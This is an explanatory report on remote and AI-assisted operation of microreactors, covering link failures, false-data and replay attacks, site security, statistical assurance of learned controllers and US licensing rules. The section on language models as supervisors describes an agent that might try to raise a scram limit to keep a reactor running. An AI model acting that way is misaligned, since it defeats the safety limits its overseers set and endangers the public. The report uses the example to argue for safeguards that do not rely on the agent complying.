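The protection system is separate from this path. Its sensors and decision logic are at the reactor, and no remote command can override it. Oncken and colleagues borrow part of their design from Westinghouse's AP1000, a large reactor already in service. If the AP1000's ordinary control system signals a valve to close while its safety system signals it to open, a priority circuit makes sure the valve opens.

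They also suggest sending each remote command to three separate controllers, at least two of which must agree before the plant acts. A key switch on the equipment would prevent anyone from reprogramming it remotely. If the site is unattended, however, a technician would have to travel there for every software update, which would delay urgent security fixes.

### Slow and broken links

Measurements travel from the reactor's sensors to its local control system and then to the remote centre. If the link to the centre breaks, the local control system still receives the readings, but the centre does not.

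| | Link is slow | Link is cut | Data are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings sent to the centre | The operator acts on an old picture | The operator sees nothing | The operator may miss a fault or respond to one that does not exist |
| Commands sent to the reactor | Power changes late | The reactor keeps its last setting or follows a stored fallback rule | The reactor receives an unauthorised request, and local limits determine how much harm it can do |

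In *Opportunities and Challenges for Remote Microreactor Operations* (2023), the Idaho team of Stevens, Oncken and colleagues expects microreactors to run at fairly steady power, so a delay of even a few seconds in an ordinary power command would matter little. But in an emergency, operators would want a full view of the plant and might need to send a shutdown command quickly. The team suggests this could require separate channels for control, safety and monitoring.

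Delay matters most when power is changing fast. In the earlier example of a reactor that doubles its power every 48 seconds, readings that arrive 30 seconds late would leave the true power 54 per cent above the figure on the operator's screen. The reactor's own control and protection systems have to handle changes this fast.

A delayed command can also be wrong by the time it arrives. A request for 90 per cent power might have been sensible when the operator sent it, but a pump may have failed since then. The reactor should discard commands that are too old and check the rest against its current readings. It should also reject commands to raise power if the centre has stopped receiving data, since the operator would not be able to see the reactor's current state.

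### Continue, reduce power or shut down

Reactors in classes 2 and 3 need no command from the centre to stay safe, so a cut link threatens their output but not public safety. If that claim holds for a particular design, the developer can choose what the reactor does after losing contact mainly by weighing the costs to the customer.

If remote supervision is interrupted, a reactor that continues at the same power keeps supplying heat and electricity, but a slow fault could develop that a person would have noticed and the local automation does not. Reducing power leaves wider safety margins, but the customer has to cut demand by the same amount or start another generator. On a small isolated grid, supply and demand must match from moment to moment, and Stevens and colleagues warn that an interruption in remote operation could destabilise or even collapse such a grid.

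Shutting down the reactor whenever the connection is lost is the easiest rule to defend to a regulator, but it is the most expensive one for a mine that relies on the reactor for heat in winter. It also lets anyone who can cut the connection turn off the mine's heating.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the link to a 5 MW plant drops for ten minutes 20 times a year, and each restart takes 12 hours. A reactor that shuts down whenever it loses contact would lose 240 hours of operation a year, or 1,200 MWh. At $100 per MWh, that is $120,000, and the mine could lose far more. Waiting an hour before shutting down would avoid all 20 shutdowns and add very little risk if the core can cool itself for days.

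A staged rule therefore seems best for most isolated sites. After losing contact, the reactor would keep running for a set period as long as its instrument readings agreed, then drop to the power needed for essential heat. It would shut down if a local fault appeared or if contact was not restored within the time allowed by the safety case.

Restarting is harder to plan for, because a reactor that needs a remote command to restart stays off until the link returns. A blizzard could cut the link, ground the aircraft that would bring a technician and raise the demand for heat, so the licensee can't treat these as independent events. The site would need backup heat for the longest plausible outage, and preferably a second link by a different route. Both would reduce the savings from removing the operators. Before relying on the arrangement, the licensee could disconnect the link without warning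 while the plant was supplying its customer, and see whether the grid stayed up.

### A trial between California and New Mexico

Operators have already run unfueled reactor equipment from another state. For the doctoral dissertation *Evaluating Remote Operations for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control* at the University of California, Berkeley, Alivisatos (2023) worked with Kairos Power, which is developing a reactor cooled by molten salt. The company's electrically heated test unit in Albuquerque, New Mexico, had a vessel, a pump and a control-rod system.

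Two operators at the company's headquarters in Alameda, California, moved a control rod while two colleagues stood by in Albuquerque. The Alameda operators withdrew and inserted the rod manually, then watched automatic equipment move it through several cycles. They also tried to enter positions outside the permitted range to test the software's limits. The Albuquerque crew never had to intervene. At the end, it took back control by cutting off the remote workstations' access.

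Afterwards, one remote operator said it was unclear whether 100 per cent meant the rod was fully inserted or fully withdrawn. The other noticed a delay between commands and the equipment's response. The local control room had the same delay, which Alivisatos attributes to a programming error, not to distance. Both rooms had identical screens, so the label could have confused a local operator too.

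The trial is good evidence that a prepared crew can carry out a planned procedure remotely. Alivisatos did not test the system's cybersecurity, and the procedure did not include losing the connection. The remote operators also had a local team that could take over at any moment, which an unattended site would lack. One operator found this reassuring because the local team knew the equipment better.

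### Readings that look right

Encryption protects readings on their way to the control centre, but not if an intruder has already gained access to the computer that sends them. The intruder could then replace true readings with false ones, which engineers call false data injection. In a replay attack, the false readings are recordings from normal operation, so they look plausible.

One defence is to check whether readings and commands make physical sense. *Risk Analysis for Remote Operation of Microreactors* (Culler, Oncken and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with one digital twin at the reactor and another at the control centre. A command goes through only if both twins predict that it is safe. The operator's screen shows the readings only if both twins find them consistent with the expected state of the plant. Otherwise, it shows an alert.

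Two digital twins give less protection than they seem to if both use the same model, because they will share its errors. They also have to be accurate. The estimates from PUR-1's twin differed from the measured power by 9.2 per cent on average, so it would have difficulty detecting a false power reading that was only 3 per cent off. A stricter check would catch more false readings but also block more valid ones.

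Purdue researchers have tested detectors on data from PUR-1. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained on recordings of normal operation to predict eight reactor signals. The software flags a possible problem when the readings differ too much from the predictions. It then estimates which signals caused the mismatch, and fixed rules help distinguish falsified data from ordinary faults. The detector identified replayed data with over 93 per cent accuracy and a false positive rate below 1 per cent.

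Even a false-positive rate below 1 per cent could be a nuisance. If a detector made one decision every second, a 1 per cent rate would produce 864 false positives a day at each reactor. Many would probably be consecutive, so there would be fewer separate alarms, but a supervisor with ten reactors might still learn to ignore them.

Dahm and colleagues acknowledge that false readings close enough to the true ones will escape detection. They argue that such readings also do little harm, so the detector only needs to react before the difference becomes dangerous. For example, if harm begins at an error of 10 per cent, a detector that can pick up a 3 per cent error can give a warning in time, but one that can detect only errors above 12 per cent because of a noisy sensor will react too late.

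Chatzidakis (2025) presented the team's first results on detecting attacks. By March 2026 the tests included extra noise and a small false bias in the sensor readings. A bias can be harder to recognise than noise, because readings that are always 2 per cent too high look much like those from a sensor that needs recalibrating. Chatzidakis concluded that the best achievable performance depends strongly on the algorithm and the data.

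Dahm and colleagues trained only on normal data, which partly avoids the shortage of abnormal data that limits such systems. But without examples of real attacks, nobody can measure how many a detector would miss. Researchers can create their own examples, but only of attacks they have thought of. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) describes a setup in which a separate computer feeds false data to a monitoring workstation at PUR-1. This tests whether software notices the false readings, but not what would happen at a reactor whose controls relied on them.

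Software can also look for intruders in network traffic. In *Small Modular Reactor*, Fink, Moore and Vann (2025) at Savannah River National Laboratory studied how machine learning could use traffic records to detect threats early, especially at unattended, remote reactors.

A reactor built now would depend on authenticated commands for decades, so its licensee also needs to be able to replace the cryptography that authenticates them without rebuilding the control system. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

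Purdue has tried one alternative at PUR-1. *Demonstration of Quantum-Secure Communications in a Nuclear Reactor* (2025) considers using it to send 68 core signals to a remote operator in real time and about 2,000 signals to remote storage. Even with better cryptography, the fixed list of commands is still needed, because it would limit what someone who forged a command could ask the reactor to do.

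### How large is the risk?

Culler and colleagues scored the dangers of their proposed system, including broken sensors, network failures, hacking and bad software updates. They rated each danger's likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two ratings. Before countermeasures, the scores ranged from 2 to 20 out of 25. Countermeasures such as separating networks, keeping backups and practising for lost communications lowered the scores, mainly by reducing the consequences. The team concluded that remote operation does not require new kinds of security.

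These scores are judgements about a system at the concept stage, not measured failure rates. Multiplying them can also give the same score to events that are not equally serious at an unattended site. An event expected about once in ten years that needs immediate work on site scores 2 × 5 = 10, as does an annual event with only delayed effects (5 × 2). The first is much worse if the nearest technician is a day's journey away.

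Attacks on other utilities suggest what a reactor licensee should expect. Oncken and colleagues review five, including one that cut power to about 225,000 people in Ukraine for about six hours in 2015. In 2024, intruders changed settings at a water plant in Muleshoe, Texas, and a tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. Another Texas utility, in Hale Center, disconnected its system after 37,000 failed login attempts in four days.

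Oncken and colleagues argue that similar attacks on their class 2 and 3 designs could have stopped a reactor from producing power but not made it unsafe. But both Texas utilities recovered by switching to manual operation. An unattended reactor has nobody to do that, so its stored fallback rule would have to keep the customer supplied until the licensee restored the link or someone arrived.

### Guarding a site with no staff

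Intruders can also attack the site, to steal nuclear material or sabotage the plant. Physical protection relies on sensors and cameras to detect intruders, barriers to delay them, and people to respond. The responders have to arrive before the intruders finish, and only delay after detection gives responders time to get there.

Suppose an intruder needs 30 minutes to get through the barriers and staff need two minutes to confirm that an alarm is real. Responders then have 28 minutes to reach the intruder. Guards on site can easily do that, but if the nearest police are three hours away, the barriers have to hold for more than three hours.

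Burying the reactor is one way to gain time. Sandia National Laboratories' *Microreactor Security-by-Design Recommendations for Domestic and International Deployments* examines a hypothetical underground microreactor with a separate entrance building above it. Security specialists devised two attack scenarios, and the design team evaluated the protection against them.

The US rules that Oncken and colleagues applied require at least ten armed responders inside the protected area at all times. By the earlier estimate, one post staffed around the clock adds about $25 per MWh to the cost of power from a 5 MW plant, so ten would add about $250 per MWh, two and a half times the cost of four licensed operator posts. A developer who removed every operator but kept the guards would eliminate only the smaller expense and still have people on site day and night.

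News from the States reports that people still disagree about whether small reactors need the traditional "guns, gates and guards." Many small reactors will probably be closer to towns than large plants are, so police could reach them sooner, but a successful attack could harm more people because more would live nearby.

Moving the operators to a remote centre can also create a second site that needs physical security. Oncken and colleagues conclude that if the centre is officially the reactor's main control room, it needs controlled access, intrusion detection and bullet-resistant construction, even if nothing the operators do there can affect the reactor's safety.

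Security staff who monitor an unattended site remotely also depend on a data link. If their alarms and cameras share the operators' connection, one failure cuts off both groups, and nobody can tell whether a cable has broken or an intrusion has begun. A licensee whose link drops 20 times a year can't send a response team by air each time, so the alarms need their own connection.

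## Whether an AI controller can be shown to be safe enough

An AI controller may make dangerous mistakes even if no intruder can reach it. A licensee that wants to rely on one has to show in its safety case that these mistakes will be rare enough. Engineers developed the nuclear industry's methods for showing this around software that people write line by line, and several of those methods do not work for a learned controller.

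### How engineers assure nuclear software

Engineers sort a plant's equipment into safety classes according to how much harm its failure could do. Software that scrams the reactor is in the highest class and must meet strict standards, such as IEC 60880 internationally or IEEE 7-4.3.2 in the United States.

Work on such software starts with a complete list of what it must do. One requirement might be to scram the reactor when two of four sensors show the coolant above 550°C. A reviewer can trace that requirement to part of the design, then to a few lines of code and the tests that exercise them. If a test fails, a programmer corrects the code, works out what else the change could affect and repeats the relevant tests. Software built this way behaves predictably. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, UK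 and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), notes that reactor operators can memorise the logic of their circuits and readily notice when one misbehaves.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects two kinds of evidence, which the safety consultancy Adelard describes in its report for the regulator, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). The developer must show that it followed good practice from specification to commissioning, and independent assessors must examine and test the product. Both can miss a fault, so designers also add a safeguard that works differently, an approach called diversity. A CANDU reactor, for example, has two shutdown systems that work in different ways.

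A learned controller has no complete list of requirements. Engineers use machine learning for tasks whose right answers they cannot write down, and Adelard points out that they would probably write ordinary software if they could. The training data or the reward takes the place of the specification. Thousands of numerical weights contribute to each decision, so engineers cannot match a requirement to particular lines of code. To fix an error, they have to retrain the network, which can change its behaviour everywhere, so they must repeat every test and may find new errors. A controller that kept learning in service would need evidence for every version it might become, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

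Ordinary tools that analyse code without running it can still prove that the program containing the network will never crash, but they cannot show that the network will choose the right rod position.

Test results are also harder to interpret for a network. If the 550°C program works at 549 and 551 degrees, an engineer who has read the code can be confident about 600. A network that is right at two nearby points can still be wrong between them. To be sure from tests alone, engineers would have to try every input, which is possible only for the smallest networks. El-Genk and Schriener's start-up network takes three numbers as inputs. If each has 1,000 levels, there are a billion combinations, which a computer checking 1,000 a second could finish in 12 days, provided somebody had defined the right answer for each. With eight inputs there would be 10²⁴ combinations, too many to check.

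### How much testing can show

If nobody can verify a controller by reading it, engineers can still run it and count failures. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the true failure probability is below p, n has to be large enough to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

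(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. To support a failure probability of one in 10,000, the controller has to complete 30,000 trials without failing. If it fails once, the number of trials required rises to about 47,000. If engineers then correct the fault, they have to restart the trials because the controller is now a new version.

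If a continuously running controller has a failure rate λ, the chance of no failures in a running time T is e^(−λT). Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than λ takes about 3/λ of running time without a failure.

| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Failure-free evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Fails at most once in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| Fails at most once in 100,000 demands | 300,000 demands |
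| Fails at most once a year | 3 years |
| Fails at most once in 10 million hours | 3,400 years |
| Fails at most once in a billion hours | 340,000 years |

Even at a failure rate of one in ten million per hour, a fleet of 1,000 reactors would have a failure about every 14 months.

Two papers from 1993 made this problem widely known. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Finding and removing bugs during testing does not save enough time. Extrapolating from an experiment on six programs, Butler and Finelli calculated that finding the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and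 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. This observer should assign a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to the program running for another t hours without failing. A controller that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of getting through the next 1,000.

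Butler and Finelli showed that faster testing helps more when a system has to respond less often in service. If each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers can collect the evidence in 16 days for a program that receives one input a month, but they need over a million years for one that receives ten inputs a second. A protection system that has to act a few times a year is therefore far easier to test than a controller that acts every second.

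The compressed plant model that Lim and colleagues used for training covers five years in about a second, so it could simulate 3,400 years of operation in about 11 minutes. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, observed that when simulated testing becomes easy, the main doubt shifts to whether the test equipment is right and can detect a wrong answer. Lim and colleagues' governor let a temperature exceed its limit because its model was slightly wrong, and 11 minutes of perfect results on such a model would not have revealed the error.

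Littlewood and Strigini also said that the limit of what engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence. Their work had commonly been misread as setting a fixed number. They found it discouraging that requirements had grown stricter without matching progress in testing whether systems meet them. The protection system of the UK's Sizewell B reactor had needed a failure probability of no more than one in 10 million demands, while that of the proposed UK EPR needed one in a billion.

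Some engineers reject failure probabilities for software because a design fault is either there or not. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can calculate a meaningful probability in at least one case, though probably not in all. Ashmore added that where they can, they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely comply with a standard.

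### Starting from more than ignorance

The 3/p rule does not take into account what engineers know about a design before testing it. Zhao, Robu and Flynn proposed a way to use that knowledge for self-driving cars without being too optimistic, called conservative Bayesian inference (*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, 2019). The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method then assumes the worst case consistent with those statements (*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020).

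Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a program has no faults at all and knows nothing else. The target is a failure probability of at most one in 10,000. The least favourable assumption is that the remaining 10 per cent of belief belongs to a program that just misses the target, because such a program is the hardest to expose. After n tests without a failure, confidence that the program meets the target is

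0.9 / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ]

With this starting belief, reaching 95 per cent confidence takes about 7,500 tests instead of 30,000. For a rate of one failure in ten million hours, it cuts the time needed from 3,400 years to about 850.

The saving depends on having good grounds for being 90 per cent sure that the software has no errors. Reviews and mathematical proofs might supply those grounds for a short protection program with a clear specification. But Adelard considers it effectively impossible to eliminate every error from a learned controller, so an assessor could hardly start out 90 per cent sure that it had none. The method therefore helps most with simple software, whose safety is already the easiest to demonstrate.

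Experience from one setting also counts for less in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which an assessor starts 80 per cent confident in a vehicle's software. After 200 failure-free scenarios in a new environment, confidence is 84.4 per cent. Another 1,000 from the old environment raise it only to about 89.9 per cent, and further scenarios from the old environment add little. A developer who has run a controller at a mine in Nevada should expect similarly limited credit for that experience in the Arctic.

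Licensees could instead gather evidence gradually. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this works for aircraft. A regulator needs only enough confidence in a new type to let a few aircraft fly for the first six months, rather than proof that the type will fly safely for its whole life. A safe record then supports a longer period with more aircraft. Suppose ten reactors have run for a year without a serious controller error. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance that all ten get through another year without one is only 50 per cent, but the chance for the next month is 92 per cent.

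Operating experience cannot justify an AI controller's first period of operation, and a software update can cast doubt on whether earlier experience justifies later periods. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that test results support a reliability claim only for the version tested. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), newer methods can carry some evidence across an update if the assessor can assume that the change was an improvement. That assumption is hard to defend when the update involves retraining a neural network.

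### Bounding the controller

The usual answer is to leave the controller unproven and rely on the separate protection system, which is simpler and so easier to prove.

Suppose the controller makes one dangerous mistake a year, and the protection system fails to stop one in 100,000 of these mistakes. If the two failures are independent, there will be one accident every 100,000 years on average.

Dividing the job this way greatly reduces the testing. Showing that the controller alone causes no more than one accident in 100,000 years would take 300,000 years of running without a failure. With an independent protection system, the controller can make up to one mistake a year, and about three failure-free years would support that rate. The protection system must be much more reliable and needs 300,000 successful responses, which a test rig could collect in seven months at one a minute.

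The PUR-1 demonstration followed this principle. Idaho National Laboratory argues that the arrangement fits the NRC's requirements because the new equipment operated alongside the reactor's safety controls without replacing them.

*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a more formal version of the idea, in which the system's structure makes the probability of failure easy to calculate. One channel is complex, and the other is simple enough that it may have no faults. If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and assessors think there is a 1 per cent chance that the simple one has a fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. Assessors do not have to show that the two programs' failures are independent, because a fault-free program cannot fail on the same difficult inputs as its partner. But the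 calculation covers only software faults, and a fault-free program will still do the wrong thing if its sensors give wrong readings.

### When one fault defeats both systems

Now suppose that one controller failure in 1,000 also leaves the protection system unable to detect the problem. The accident rate becomes 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00001, or about 0.00101 a year. This is roughly one accident in 1,000 years, a hundred times the earlier rate. Improving the protection system hardly helps, because the rate would still be 0.001 a year even if the system never failed in any other way.

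A controller failure could blind the protection system in several ways:

- Both systems use the same temperature sensor. When it reads low, the controller raises power and the protection system sees nothing wrong.
- The controller moves rods in a pattern that shifts power to a part of the core that the detectors cover badly. Chernobyl's low-power detectors had this kind of blind spot.
- Engineers calibrate both systems with the same digital twin, which has an error in it.
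- One programming tool wrote the code for both. Adelard expects commercial products to contain more and more code written by language models, so two suppliers who never met could end up with the same mistake.

Testing cannot rule these out. Engineers would need to see 300,000 controller failures even to show that fewer than one in 100,000 blinds the protection system. They have to rely on the design instead: separate sensors, power supplies and computers, and a data diode on the protection system's outgoing link.

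Adding a second learned controller to check the first would be a poor substitute for evidence that the first is safe enough. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini reviewed in 1993, separate teams wrote versions of the same program. The combined versions were more reliable than a single version, but by much less than if they had failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that using different versions has some benefit, but no agreement on its size. Two networks trained on the same simulator would probably have even more in common than two programs written by separate teams.

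A fleet adds another common cause of failure. If 50 reactors receive the same faulty update, their controllers may all fail in the same week. The protection systems should still shut the reactors down, but a remote crew would have to handle 50 scrams at once.

### What the boundary misses

A protection system acts only when a reading crosses a set limit, so it can miss damage that builds up slowly while every reading is normal. Dave, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors*, simulated a 40 per cent power reduction in a salt-cooled reactor under ordinary control. Temperatures in the core stayed within one degree of their normal values, but two temperatures in the second salt circuit shifted by about 2 and 6 degrees. Neither change would justify a scram, but such changes fatigue the metal if they are repeated every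 day, and hotter salt corrodes it faster. Their supervisory program limits this wear by making only part of a requested power change. For example, if the request is to go from 100 to 60 per cent power, it might stop at 65. They state that the program does not replace the protection system.

The boundary also doesn't prevent needless scrams. The CNSC, ONR and NRC paper gives an example in which AI does not control the reactor. Instead, an AI program analyses maintenance records and recommends less work on the turbine. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip shuts down the reactor, so the protection system has to act more often than it should. If demands on the protection system rose from one a year to ten, the accident rate in the earlier example would rise to one in 10,000 years.

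A controller can also make errors that stay inside the limits. A protection system that acts at 110 per cent power will let a controller run the reactor at 100 per cent when the customer asked for 70, which could damage a small isolated grid. More seriously, the safety case assumes that accidents begin from certain conditions, and a controller may move the plant outside them without crossing any measured limit, as the crew at Chernobyl did by leaving too few rods in the core. Designers can add such conditions to the protection system, but each addition makes it more complicated and harder to prove safe.

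Tighter limits would catch more of these errors but would also give the controller less to do. Adelard notes that if every permitted output is safe, a random number generator would be safe too. A licensee would still have to show that the learned controller does the job better than a conventional one, and the simulation studies provide little evidence that it does in ordinary load following.

### Monitors, proofs and explanations

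Developers offer several methods for gaining more confidence in the controller itself.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Output limit | The command is within a fixed range | Whether it is the right command |
| Input range check | Each reading is within the range used in testing | Whether the combination of readings is familiar |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | The readings differ from the training data in ways the detector can recognise | How many unfamiliar situations it misses |
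| Confidence score | How strongly the network favours its answer | Whether the answer is right |
| Formal verification | A property holds in every case that a mathematical model covers | Whether the model matches the plant |
| Explanation method | Which inputs appear to have influenced the decision | Whether that account is true, and whether the decision is safe |

An output limit gives the strongest guarantee, because conventional software or a mechanical stop can enforce it regardless of how the network works. Detecting unfamiliar inputs would be more valuable in an accident, when the readings may resemble nothing in the training data. But the detector is usually trained on the same data as the controller, so a gap in the data affects both. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such detectors at present. It also warns that a network's confidence score is not a probability and should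 not be used in a reliability calculation. When a controller reports 99 per cent confidence, it may be wrong much more than 1 per cent of the time.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design has a stated property. It works best on the simple parts around the neural network. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) applies it to a "safety wrapper", which keeps the AI's decisions separate from the equipment that carries them out. A software tool turned the results into part of a structured safety argument, and people added several pieces of the argument by hand.

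A proof might establish that the wrapper never lets a control rod rise more than 10 cm above its starting point. The proof assumes that the position sensor is correct, but the sensor on PUR-1's auxiliary rod was sometimes wrong. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point in 1993 that a proof applies to a description of the product, never to the real product. By 2011 the tools had improved, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

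Explanation methods provide the weakest evidence of safety. According to Adelard, an explanation helps an operator only if it is correct and the operator can understand it, and current methods do not meet that standard. Explanations may still give an engineer investigating a near miss some ideas to test.

Every monitor also needs a fallback for when it detects a problem. Adelard expects control will usually pass to a person, because no conventional system could do the AI's job. An unattended reactor has no such person on site. If the learned controller only follows load, a PID controller can take over, but then the plant may not need the learned one. If it does more than that, the best fallback may be a scram, after which the reactor must be able to cool itself without help.

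### What regulators have published

The 2024 paper by the three regulators largely supports the bounding approach. It recommends the simplest suitable technology and suggests using conventional systems to limit an AI component's inputs and outputs, so that people rely on the system as a whole instead of on the AI. It sorts uses by how much autonomy the AI has and how serious its failure would be. The most demanding category includes control and protection algorithms optimised by AI, where people may not have time to check an output before the plant acts on it. The paper also raises the possibility of a common-cause failure in AI systems installed at several reactors. It is presented as neither a requirement nor guidance.

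The three regulators also state that nobody can yet quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. Failure-free trials put an upper limit on that probability only if they represent real operation, and nobody has a reliable way to show that they do for a complex network. The regulators' statement is therefore fair for most proposals, though perhaps too strong for a small network that has a few inputs and controls a well-understood plant.

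In its report for ONR, Adelard judges that an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software, but it does not rule out using AI in plants. Under UK law, licensees must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so a licensee could justify using AI by showing that its failures do no harm, that other equipment prevents the harm, or that the AI removes greater risks than it creates. Adelard recommends developing methods for AI with limited control, such as over a single valve, before attempting full autonomy. It expects full autonomy to be acceptable only where the AI has no bearing on safety or where outside constraints keep every possible action safe. Adelard's companion document, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), proposes a programme of work for the regulator.

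Regulators have begun to try out parts of such a safety case. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a project in which regulators and companies worked through two uses of AI to interpret images. They found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with existing UK rules, though the report is not a formal regulatory position. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international project whose participants drew up a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in real time. Neither project involved an AI that moves control rods.

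In the United States, the NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, though some areas needed clarification. It is also working with French and German organisations on using language software to help regulators analyse reports of events at plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency has added *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* to a series of technical reports that presents good practices and practical examples.

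Rules flexible enough to allow an AI controller do not specify how much evidence of safety a developer must provide. A worked safety case for a learned controller on a small reactor, with its test record and argument for independence open to criticism, would help more than another set of principles.

### Language models as supervisors

A language-model agent could take on more of the supervisor's job than a controller that only moves rods, because it could read alarms, consult procedures and decide what to do next. Nobody could list all its possible inputs, because they include free text, and it can combine permitted actions in ways its developers never tested.

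An agent may also reach its goal in a way nobody intended. Adelard notes that AI systems have often done this, and warns that even a goal that is clear to any person may not rule out unwanted actions in rare situations. For example, an agent told to keep the reactor running might try to raise a scram limit that the reactor was about to cross.

An instruction never to change a scram limit works only if the AI agent complies. A password stored on a computer the agent can use also depends on the agent's compliance, though to a lesser degree. A protection system does not depend on it if the system has no inbound data link and only a person with a key can change its settings.

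## What licensing rules require of human operators

A US licensee would need licensed people even if it had a convincing safety case for an AI controller. According to the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), the Atomic Energy Act requires the agency to license everyone who manipulates a reactor's controls. The NRC cannot waive that duty, but it can decide how many such people a plant needs, where they work and how they qualify. Today's large plants follow one set of rules. A newer set, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, and the NRC has proposed a third, Part 57, for microreactors.

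### Four people on every shift

Section 50.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.54) sets minimum crew sizes for today's plants. A site with one running reactor needs at least two operators and two senior operators, who hold a higher licence and direct the others. A senior operator must always be in the control room, with a second licensed person at the controls. Two running reactors that share a control room need two senior operators and three operators.

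These staffing numbers don't depend on the reactor's size. By the earlier estimate, four posts would add about $100 per MWh to the cost of a 5 MW plant's electricity. The NRC calls the requirements prescriptive and considers them inappropriate for most microreactors. It also notes that 10 CFR 50.54 does not permit a plant to change its output automatically in response to an outside signal.

A developer can apply for an exemption. To grant one, the NRC has to find that it is lawful, that it poses no undue risk and that special circumstances exist. For example, the rule might not serve its purpose at that plant, or compliance might cost far more than the NRC expected when it adopted the rule, and a microreactor developer could plausibly argue both.

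Exemptions work better for one unusual plant than for a fleet. NuScale waited two years after its last crew tests for approval of its three-person crew. The NRC estimates that Part 57 would save the agency and the industry between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion over 40 years, depending on the discount rate, mainly because developers would need fewer exemptions.

### Part 53 and the general licence

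Part 53 covers commercial reactors of any type, and developers can choose between it and the older rules. The NRC published it on 30 March 2026, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute.

Part 53 divides plants into two classes, defined in *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* (eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations). A self-reliant-mitigation facility meets five design criteria that together are meant to establish that nobody has to act to limit an accident. Every other plant is an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility. The NRC decides a plant's class when it approves the operating licence, so a developer cannot claim self-reliant status by advertising a reactor as walk-away safe.

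The test puts the claim about reactor physics, not the one about AI, into law.

An interaction-dependent plant needs operators and senior operators with individual licences, while a self-reliant plant uses generally licensed reactor operators (GLROs). A GLRO may manipulate the controls and direct other GLROs, and works under a general licence that covers everyone who meets its conditions.

Part 53 also defines a five-step training method. The licensee analyses the job, sets learning objectives, designs the course, tests whether trainees have mastered it, and revises it based on how they perform at work. The last step will be difficult at a plant where a GLRO may go for years without touching the controls, because the licensee will have little on-the-job performance to evaluate.

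Part 53 replaces the fixed crew with a staffing plan. The developer proposes a crew, the NRC approves it, and the licensee must maintain it until the reactor has permanently shut down and its fuel has been removed. A developer with strong evidence for a very small crew can therefore propose one without asking for an exemption.

### What a machine may do without a licensed person

Under § 53.740 (reproduced in eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*), even if a reactor passes the self-reliance test, the licensee may not let anyone without the appropriate licence manipulate its controls, apart from exceptions in another section. "Controls" means equipment that directly affects the reactor's reactivity or power. The following cases, at a self-reliant reactor that supplies a mine, show where the law still requires a person.

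| What happens | What § 53.740 requires |
|---|---|
| A supervisor enters a new power target | The supervisor must be a GLRO |
| A technician adjusts a pump in a way that could alter the power | The technician needs no licence, but a GLRO must be monitoring the plant |
| The mine's equipment signals for more power and the plant responds by itself | Nobody has to watch if an automatic system can refuse unsafe demands |
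| Workers change the fuel while the reactor is shut down | A GLRO must be present to supervise, with no other duties |

A plant that needs no operator for safety still needs generally licensed reactor operators (GLROs) for changes that people make, for refuelling and for whatever else its staffing plan covers.

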